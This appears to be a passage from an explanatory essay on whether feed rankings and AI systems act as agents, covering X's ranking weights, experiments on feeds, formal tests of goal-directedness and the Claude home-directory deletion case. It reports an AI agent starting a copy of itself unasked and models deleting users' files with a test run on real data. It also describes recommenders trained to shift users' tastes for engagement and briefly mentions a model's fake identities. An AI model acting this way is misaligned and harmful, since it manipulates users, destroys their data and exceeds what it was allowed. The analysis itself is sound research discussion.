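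|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | 0.300 | 1% | 0.050 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.4% | −0.173 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| **Score** | | | **0.147** | | **0.128** |

The quarrel goes on top, although the user is five times as likely to like the bread.

X has since raised the penalty for "not interested" several times. By about the start of December it was −55.72, according to Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, who reads each release of the code. With that one weight changed and everything else as before, the quarrel scores 0.097 and the bread 0.122, so the bread moves to the top. The two posts tie at a weight of about −48.6, which X passed between late September and mid-October. The user and the posts are the same as they were in August, and so are the predictions. (X also raised the weight of a like, to 0.708, which would help the bread further.)

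The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023, after an earlier release, that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. The corrections can also reverse the order. With the August weights, a stranger's quarrel post keeps 75% of its score, which leaves 0.110, and falls below a bread post from someone the user follows.

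The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will react to a post, but many people misread them as points that the post gains or loses whenever somebody reacts. Social Media Today, for example, described replies as worth about five points "per action". A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, which led to the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code on 14 August. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a one-in-20,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.012.

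This formula does not count complaints. A creator who believes that the algorithm punished her because hostile users reported her is imagining a judge who does. JOPR rightly adds that coordinated reports could still do damage through moderation or through the data used to train later models.

### Who sets the numbers

People at X choose which reactions to predict, how much weight to give each one, and what the models should look for. In August they gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns the company, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post and a search model trained to find posts that people read to the end.

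The 6% chance of a reply to the quarrel comes from a model that learned from many users' past behaviour and takes this user's own history as input. Nobody at X chooses that figure. X says the transformer "does all the heavy lifting" and that the company has removed all the hand-designed inputs and most of the hand-made rules. That fairly describes the predictions, but people set the weights applied to them by hand in a configuration file.

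Other people determined other parts of the result. The person who posted the quarrel added it to the pool of posts, and the user may have muted the word "parking". Lawmakers also played a part, since one filter removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian rules for the 2026 elections. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider code submitted by outsiders.

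Knowing who sets which number helps with disputes about political bias. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content is no longer in X's source code but in the trained model, which has learned to associate anger with holding people's attention. If so, someone searching the code for a political instruction won't find one. But X's staff can see what they reward through the weights they set and can change those weights in an afternoon, so the company has chosen to leave in place any bias that the model learned from users.

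When X published its code, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders also can't confirm that the company's servers run exactly the code it released.

### Gods, strangers and Brad

Long before X published its weights, scholars were writing about the gap between the word "algorithm" and the systems it refers to. One of the first was the communication researcher Tarleton Gillespie, in *Algorithm* (2014). Culture Digitally's *Keyword* summarises his account of four uses of the word. Programmers use it for a programming technique. The public uses it as a stand-in for a whole information system and the people with a stake in it. Companies use it to claim authority and avoid blame. Social scientists use it as shorthand for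 the spread of formal procedures into knowledge and social life.

In public use, "the algorithm" is a metonym, like "the White House" in "the White House said". Most people know roughly who works at the White House and can ask which official spoke, but few users could list the people and machines that "the algorithm" stands for.

Malte Ziewitz (2016), in *Governing Algorithms*, described a stock plot he called the algorithmic drama. Algorithms first appear powerful, ruling over finance, policing and culture. They then turn out to be inscrutable, which makes them seem even more powerful. Seaver (2018), in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, found this plot throughout the academic literature, including in a passage that likens recommender systems to strangers who have invaded human life. X's feed only partly fits the plot, because anyone can read the weights and do the sum, although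 nobody can point to the line of code that explains why the chance of a reply is 6% and not 3%.

In *The Cathedral of Computation*, the game designer and critic Ian Bogost (2015) argued that people talk about algorithms as they once talked about gods, and mistake large, untidy arrangements for single simple things. He proposed looking instead at the work involved. Netflix's strangely specific film categories depended on people hired to watch and tag films, and Google's maps depend on a fleet of cars with cameras and drivers.

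Seaver, an anthropologist, looked for those people. At a music recommendation company that he calls Whisper, he met Brad, an engineer whose team built software that generates endless playlists. To test it, Brad changed how much popularity or tempo counted and listened to the result. If he liked it, he asked a colleague to listen. The rest of the team and the product manager tried it next, followed by the whole company and a small group of users. If those users listened less, the manager could cancel the change. Seaver concludes that many human decisions lie behind any algorithmic one, and that anyone who can't see a human in the loop should "look for a bigger loop".

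His best example is a failure from 2015, when the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both African American, as gorillas. A Google manager replied within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. Wired later reported that engineers had simply stopped the system from labelling most non-human primates. The mistake stopped because staff intervened, which an account that treats the algorithm as independent can't explain. The staff's role may also explain why nobody caught the problem earlier, if the people who built and tested the system didn't think to check for it.

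Seaver goes too far when he says that there is no such thing as an algorithmic decision. Nobody at Google decided to put that label on that photograph, and nobody at X decided to put the quarrel above the bread. The staff's choices explain why the system works as it does and why it changes, but explaining a particular result also requires looking at what the model computed from its data. A user who wants to know why she saw the quarrel may need to know more about that computation than about the staff's choices.

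Pepi, in *Algorithms Are Made of People!*, takes Seaver's line further and says that an algorithm "has no agency". He cites Amazon's shops without checkouts, where cameras and software seemed to identify what customers took. Thousands of workers in India were in fact watching the videos and labelling items. That case shows how a company can present human work as automatic. But it is a poor guide to feeds, because no room full of workers could read a few thousand candidate posts each time somebody picks up a phone. Pepi's practical advice, to examine the organisation and its incentives, is sound even for software that really does run by itself. (Whether such software pursues a goal is a separate matter, which depends on how it behaves.)

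Schinkel (2023) remarks in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms* that researchers who look for "the algorithm" itself often fail to find it. Developers often can't point to it either. He is unconvinced by Seaver's proposal to treat algorithms as culture, because "culture" is at least as hard to define. He also notes a paradox, since companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, which means there must be something identifiable for the law to protect. X's release suggests that this is the code, a file of weights and a trained model, all of which a company can hide or publish. The release doesn't include the users, whose behaviour is a large part of what the public means by "the algorithm".

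None of this makes the shorthand wrong. Brooker, Dutton and Mair, in *The new ghosts in the machine*, compare it to talking about a car without discussing the engine. People can ask "why's it doing that now?" about software without trouble, unless somebody takes the phrase as a discovery about a mind. The comparison is a good one, but drivers rarely argue about whether the engine or the passengers chose the destination. People constantly argue about whether the ranking or the users determined what a feed shows, and they need to know how much of the result comes from the ranking.

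### How much of the result comes from ranking

Saying that the algorithm did something implies that things would have gone differently without it. But a feed has to put posts in some order, and even showing the newest first is an algorithm in the textbook sense. Experiments therefore compare one ordering rule with another, and the measured effect depends on both.

Some effects that people blame on ranking can appear with hardly any ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American election survey. The simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. No software learned their individual tastes, although popular posts did reach more users. The users still sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan users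 got more attention than moderate ones. When the researchers switched to a newest-first feed, attention spread more evenly, but extreme posts gained a bigger advantage.

The simulation suggests that following and reposting may be enough to produce these problems, but it can't show that they cause the problems on real platforms. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of online argument, so the simulated partisans may behave like caricatures of real ones.

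Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated users' choices from YouTube's recommendations more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They gave several automated accounts the same viewing history, copied from a real person. One account then watched what that person had watched next, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the accounts shows how the person's own choices changed what was watched, compared with following recommendations alone.

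On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of it. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly. These results are hard to reconcile with the common claim that the algorithm pushes viewers towards extremes, at least for political videos since YouTube changed its system in 2019. They don't show that recommendations had no influence on the real users, because those users' viewing histories already included videos that YouTube had recommended.

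Experiments with real users have found that ranking changes what people see more reliably than what they think. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random share of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports results for more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, didn't measurably change.

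Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the study may have compared newest-first feeds with an unusually cautious ranking. Almost everyone else on the platform also still had the ranked feed, so if ranking leads people to write angrier posts, participants with newest-first feeds would still have seen those posts.

The evidence on anger itself comes mostly from Twitter, where ranking does have an effect of its own. In early 2023 Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. Their *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) found that 52% of the political posts in the newest-first feed already expressed anger, and that ranking raised the share to 62%. Users didn't prefer the political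 posts that the ranking had picked.

A later study of X found a similar mismatch with what people care about. Researchers surveyed 715 users about their values and compared their For You feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers attribute this to people often responding to posts because they disagree with them, which the ranking counts as interest. The quarrel about parking in the worked example likewise rose to the top because it was expected to get replies.

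Changing the order of posts can also change how people feel about the other political party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and their feelings towards that party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Others saw more of these posts, and their feelings cooled by about the same amount. The effect is small, but it appeared within ten days, while the users and the accounts they followed stayed the same.

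The clearest political effect comes from an experiment that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran on X in 2023 and published in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on current issues became more conservative. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party identification and dislike of the other side didn't measurably change.

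Switching people from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect. The researchers explain that the ranked feed promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so their newest-first feeds still contained posts from accounts they had found through the ranked one. A newest-first feed is therefore not purely a record of the user's own taste, because the ranking may have influenced which accounts the user chose to follow.

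## Tests for whether describing a system as an agent improves prediction

The experiments on X show that a ranking can change whom people follow, but not whether the ranking program was pursuing that change or only causing it, as a river causes erosion. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell the difference. Most are based on the idea that something counts as an agent if describing it as one helps you predict its behavior better than a plainer description would.

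### Thermostats, chess programs and a system of fines

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the classic case for ascribing beliefs and desires to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. In his best-known example, he ascribed only three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He granted that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he chose a simple case to make clear what ascribing them means. He expected the practice to be useful for machines whose workings people know only in part.

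Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a chess computer predicts its moves by following the currents through its chips. This is too slow to be practical, but it would work even if the machine were malfunctioning. The *design stance* relies on knowing what the programmers built the machine to do and assuming that it works. The *intentional stance* involves predicting moves from what the program supposedly wants, as in the earlier example of the queen. This is quicker than the design stance but riskier, because the prediction fails if the program plays badly.

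The intentional stance does not help predict how a stone falls. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who supposes a stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls in a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly.

Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who wanted programming to be a branch of mathematics, thought that talking about programs as if they were people did real harm. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he proposed that university departments charge small fines for it. He complained that whenever he had heard programs described as wanting, knowing or expecting things, the description had caused confusion. His main objection was that people act in time, so a programmer who pictures a program as a person ends up following it step by step. For example, a programmer can check a loop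 that adds up a list of numbers by imagining the program picking up one number after another, but this only checks the lists she tries. If she notices instead that after each pass the running total equals the sum of the numbers so far, she can prove the loop correct for lists of any length. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write proofs like this, and thought that talk of wanting and knowing discouraged them.

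He is right about the loop, but a proof is possible only when somebody can reason about the program, and McCarthy recommended mental terms mainly for machines that people don't fully understand. A large neural network consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove from them that it will play good chess. Its engineers can often predict its behavior better from what they trained it to achieve.

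### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They set the design stance aside and compare two kinds of description. A "device" description links what a system senses directly to what it does, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" description names a goal and works out the behaviour from it, as in "takes the shortest way to the red balloon". Each description gives some probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. Let *A* be the average of these probabilities over all the agent descriptions on the observer's list, and *D* the average over all the device descriptions. If she starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives

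*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes six moves, each in one of four directions, and ends up at its charger. An observer considers two goals, reaching the charger and reaching the front door, which lies the other way. She also considers two device descriptions. In one, the robot goes straight and turns right when it bumps into something, and in the other, it moves at random. She weights the two goals equally, and the two device descriptions equally. Because robots make mistakes, for each goal and for the bumping rule she assigns a 90% probability to the predicted move and splits the other 10% among the remaining three.

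If the hall is empty and the charger is straight ahead, the charger goal and the bumping rule both predict all six moves, so each gives the route a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.531. If a sofa stands in the way and the robot takes the shortest route round it, the charger goal still predicts all six moves, but the bumping rule predicts only four. The probability the bumping rule gives the route is then 0.9⁴ × (1/30)², or 0.0007.

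| | Empty hall | Hall with sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Charger goal | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Door goal | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| **Agent average (*A*)** | **0.266** | **0.266** |
| Bumping rule | 0.531 | 0.0007 |
| Random movement | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| **Device average (*D*)** | **0.266** | **0.0005** |
| **Probability of "agent"** | **50%** | **99.8%** |

An observer who watches a robot go straight to its charger across an empty hall learns nothing about whether a goal or a mechanism better predicts its behaviour. A thermostat is a similar case, because a goal and a switching rule predict its behaviour equally well.

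The result also depends on which descriptions the observer includes. Suppose she hears that the factory may have stored this exact route in the robot's memory, and she gives that possibility the same weight as each other device description. The probability that the robot is an agent drops from 99.8% to 60%. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues address this by halving a description's weight for every extra bit of length. A stored route usually takes longer to write down than a destination, so it gets less weight. But the right penalty is not obvious. They note that if device descriptions are penalized for computing time while agent descriptions are not penalized for planning, everything may start to look like an agent.

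One test of the method used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was overwhelmingly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description had a probability of about 99.9%. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because it was unlikely to reach that balloon by accident. When the triangle turned at every wall, a simple turning rule predicted its movement much better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

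A system that only reacts can still be easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that picks a move without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether a system is an agent by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes as well. They worry that a test based only on what a system has done could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. If someone widens the pipe, the rock does not adjust, but a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price.

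Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice underfoot. It ends up on the side it heads for 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading left now gives the 70% chance. A mouse that gets enough trials to learn about the new ice, and then starts heading left in order to end up on the right, has passed the test.

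Another change can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat goes on switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Once training is over, the program usually keeps the habits it has learned, but training it again in a changed world would produce different habits. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness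 from the process that made them. (Some frozen programs can still adapt. An AI agent that reads in an error message that a command now does something else may switch to another command without any retraining.)

### Scoring a goal

The mouse either passes Kenton's test or fails it, but real behaviour is often only roughly aimed at something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore calculate a score for how much a supposed goal helps to predict a system's choices, compared with guessing at random:

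score = average log-probability of the choices, given the goal − average log-probability under random guessing.

The log-probability is a standard measure of predictive accuracy, and it is closer to zero when the prediction is better. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If we assume that the mouse wants cheese but is sometimes clumsy, the best prediction is 80% "towards" and 20% "away". The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting 50% for each direction gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

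A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and running away every time is just as unlikely to be one. A system scores zero for any goal concerning something it can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated systems that had to reach a target area on a grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the best possible behaviour got a lower score, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway. Reaching an easy target is weak evidence that a system was trying to reach it. Similarly, an angry post at the top of a feed is weak evidence about the ranking's goal if half of the political posts by people the user follows were angry to begin with, as they were in the Twitter study.

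### Goals that fit everything

Talk of goals can be made to fit anything, and this is the main technical difficulty with all such tests. Economists and computer scientists write a goal as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the function gives every outcome the same number:

*U*(*x*) = *c* for every outcome *x*.

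If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action achieves the maximum, so any behaviour is optimal and even a rock counts as a perfect agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall that this is a classic result in research on inferring goals from behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, similarly prove that every system in a broad class has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Only the deterministic systems have an interpretation that fits their behaviour and no other behaviour.

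A goal tailored to a system's behaviour is as empty as a constant one. An observer can always say that a system wanted to do exactly what it did, or, in an example from Abel and colleagues, that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only goals that concern the system's effects on the world, not its own actions. For the same reason, they see little point in asking how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, much as Orseau and colleagues do.

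The constant goal does badly in all of the tests. It ranks all of the vacuum cleaner's moves equally, so each move gets a probability of 25% and the whole route gets 0.0002, the same as for random movement. MacDermott's score for it is zero. In Kenton's test, a system that is indifferent to every outcome has no reason to adapt when the effects of its actions change.

A claim about a goal has content only if some behaviour would count against it. Someone who says that the algorithm wants to keep users angry should be able to say what the feed would not show if that were true. If they count a quarrel as proof that the algorithm is provoking users, and a baking video as proof that it is lulling them before the next quarrel, the claim can't help predict what the feed will show next.

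### Two recommender systems

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook mentioned earlier, argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change its users, because it is easier to choose items that people will click on when their tastes are predictable. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Whether an algorithm is rewarded for changing its users depends on how its engineers trained it.

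Imagine two recommender systems that choose one video a day for the same user. Engineers trained the *next-click system* to show whatever she is most likely to click on now. They trained the *long-run system*, by reinforcement learning, to collect as many clicks as possible over two days. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a baking video and a 30% chance of clicking on a quarrel. But if a quarrel appears on Monday, she gets drawn into the dispute, and her chance of clicking on another quarrel on Tuesday rises to 90%. The expected number of clicks is

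- baking on both days: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0;
- quarrels on both days: 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

The next-click system shows baking on both Monday and Tuesday. The long-run system shows quarrels, even though they get fewer clicks on Monday, because they change the user so that she clicks more on Tuesday.

We can apply Kenton's test by supposing that quarrels leave users unchanged, so her chance of clicking on one is 30% on both days. A quarrel on Monday followed by baking on Tuesday would then bring only 0.8 clicks. After retraining, the long-run system switches to baking on both days. The next-click system still shows baking, because Tuesday's clicks never counted towards its choice on Monday.

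Saying "it wants to change you" therefore helps predict what the long-run system will do. The system will pass over the item a user is most likely to click when showing a less likely one would change the user profitably, and after retraining it will stop doing so if the change is no longer profitable. For the next-click system, the description adds no predictions to those that follow from "it shows what you will probably click on". That system may still change a user, for instance by making her keener on baking, but only as a side effect.

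Russell later tested the idea in a simulation with Micah Carroll, Dragan and other colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' tastes toward those parts. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole series of recommendations. A variant of the second was also rewarded for recommending items that users would have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

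The researchers valued the items that users chose in three ways, and averaged the totals over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, penalised for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

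The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items its users ended up choosing were worth nothing to them when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though much less.

This is good evidence that the incentive Russell described can produce the behaviour he feared. We can learn little from it about how often that happens on real platforms, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on the incentive. They also took their model of how tastes change from economic theory, and real users' tastes may change differently. A random feed only roughly approximates having no recommender.

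Some commercial systems are hard to classify. X's published ranking looks more like the next-click system, since it adds up predicted reactions to each post. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube and Meta have been among the leaders in using reinforcement learning for recommendations. A company can also pursue long-run engagement with a next-click system. If its staff test many versions and keep whichever one brings users back most often over several months, they may be selecting for changes in users that the program itself never takes into account. As with the thermostat, the program could pass Kenton's test only if considered together with the people who adjust it.

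Kenton and colleagues found a subtler problem with an earlier proposal for a safe recommender. The proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that changing the real user would not increase its reward. But companies usually build such models from the clicks of past users, whom recommendations had already influenced. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender after retraining. The recommender would then be adapting to how people change, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. Anyone checking whether a recommender is trying to influence users therefore needs to know where its predictions come from, as well as what it maximises.

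### How much depends on the observer

The tests can give different results. A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, but on its own it fails Kenton's test. Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think such differences are unavoidable. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition. When someone feels her way with a stick, the observer has to decide whether the stick is part of her. To decide whether a thermostat adapts, the observer has to choose whether any change in its output counts or only a change in the rule it follows. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that nobody can measure agency without one.

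Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* by looking for cases where MacDermott's measure fails. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse searching hard for cheese gets the same score as one strolling about. If there is a black hole instead, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, so an observer can't tell from its choices whether it wanted to. They also ask how finely an observer should describe a goal, since a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. When two mice compete, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

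MacDermott and colleagues offer their score as a measure of evidence of goals and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals, so the missing cheese is not a serious problem. Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for other food and see what the mouse does, but some finer distinction will always remain untested.

Tests that look inside a system instead of watching its behaviour also depend on the observer. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, would check whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs that change correctly with each new input, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it, which makes the observer's interpretation part of the definition. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards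 Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a program to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its training had rewarded it on a few words or on all of them. The program also worked on a second dataset. But they had to assume that rarer rewards make a model more goal-directed, which Rajcic and Søgaard object to.

Abel, Rajcic and their co-authors are right that nobody can test for agency without first choosing what to measure, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits use the road as that frame. Similarly, once someone has asked whether a recommender adapts to the way its users' tastes change, any observer who ran the experiment would find the same difference between the two systems in the example. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good basis for choosing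 a frame.

List goes further and argues that a description in terms of goals may be indispensable. An AI system, like a person, can be described at several levels, including currents in chips, software and, for some systems, goals and representations. He argues that a good explanation of an action identifies what made the difference to it. If one of the long-run system's many learned numbers had been slightly different, it would almost certainly still have shown the quarrel. If its goal had been to get clicks on Monday only, it would have shown baking. The goal made the difference, and a complete list of the calculations would hide that. People who ask why a system did something usually want to know why it did that rather than something else, and describing its goals answers that kind of question well.

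This argument is strong against the view that the code is the only real explanation, but weaker against the design stance. "Engineers trained it to collect clicks over two days" also explains why the quarrel appeared, without any claim that the software wants anything. It is harder to explain a system's behavior without goals when the system finds steps that nobody designed. For example, knowing how Mythos 5 was trained would hardly have led anyone to expect its fake identities.

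Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems have meaningful agency, and no result of this kind would be enough to meet his requirements for it. He attributes even their surprising behaviour to complexity, randomness or error, with no intention or internal representation behind it. The claim about representation can be tested, and some evidence contradicts it. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened. Rehak also requires conscious decision and responsibility, which the tests don't address. A recommender and its training process could pass every test without meeting either requirement.

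## What acts when "AI" or a model's name is the subject

Anyone testing whether Claude is an agent must first decide what "Claude" refers to. Anthropic uses the name for a family of models. Users also use it for the conversation on their screen, the coding tool that runs commands on their computer, and sometimes the company. "Claude deleted the files" could refer to any of these, and anyone who wants to prevent another deletion needs to know which.

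### Six candidates for one deletion

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost most of what was on his work computer. He ran many AI coding agents, which kept filling the temporary folder with junk. He asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a program that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what followed. Guillemot complained that Fable's script was too complicated, and Fable, without being asked, started a second copy of itself to look for design faults. Anthropic's safety software flagged the work as risky and passed it to the less capable Opus 5, then to the still weaker Opus 4.8.

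Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could lead the program to delete files elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder, and tested it on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. CafeF's *Nhờ Claude kiểm tra công cụ chống xóa nhầm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese account of the case, explains the mistake. The test correctly identified the home directory as off limits. But the clean-up code that ran afterwards used the same variable name for the folder under test and the folder to remove, so it removed the real home directory, about 700 gigabytes. (Guillemot later pieced many of the files together from copies elsewhere, using a rival company's AI agent.)

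In his own account, *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) first wrote that "Fable nuked my entire dev machine", then that Claude had decided to run the test, and later that Opus 4.8 had written the script. He used three names for what did it, and he could have meant at least six different things.

| What "Claude" refers to | Explanation of the deletion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights, the learned numbers that all copies of a model share | Opus 4.8 is prone to this kind of coding mistake | Retrain it or use a better model |
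| One running copy | This copy reused a variable name in one script | Stop it and start another |
| The character that the model presents in conversation | The assistant was careless with someone's files | Train or instruct it to be more cautious |
| The model with its tools and instructions | The set-up let a test run on real files | Run tests on a disposable copy of the machine |
| The user | Guillemot gave his agents access to his home directory | Restrict access and keep backups |
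| The company | Anthropic's safety software changed the model partway through | Pause and ask the user instead |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The change of model is an obvious possible cause, and Tom's Hardware suggests it may have contributed. But as CafeF points out, there is no evidence that Fable would have avoided the mistake, and Anthropic had not confirmed that the switch caused it. Giving both models the same task a few hundred times would show how much difference the weights made.

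A similar fault in another company's product suggests that the set-up matters more than the model. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files, most often when they had given it full access to the computer without a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes do no harm. The model tried to change the home directory setting to a temporary folder and deleted the home directory by mistake. If models from two companies can make similar mistakes, restricting access is probably a better remedy than switching models.

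Stopping the running copy rarely helps much. Guillemot stopped his too late, and a fresh copy would have had the same weights. People can also mistake one copy for another. Willison (2025) quotes Claude telling a user, based on a log, that "the Claude Code instance" had accidentally included the home directory in a deletion command. The Claude that explained the mistake was apparently a different running copy from the one that made it.

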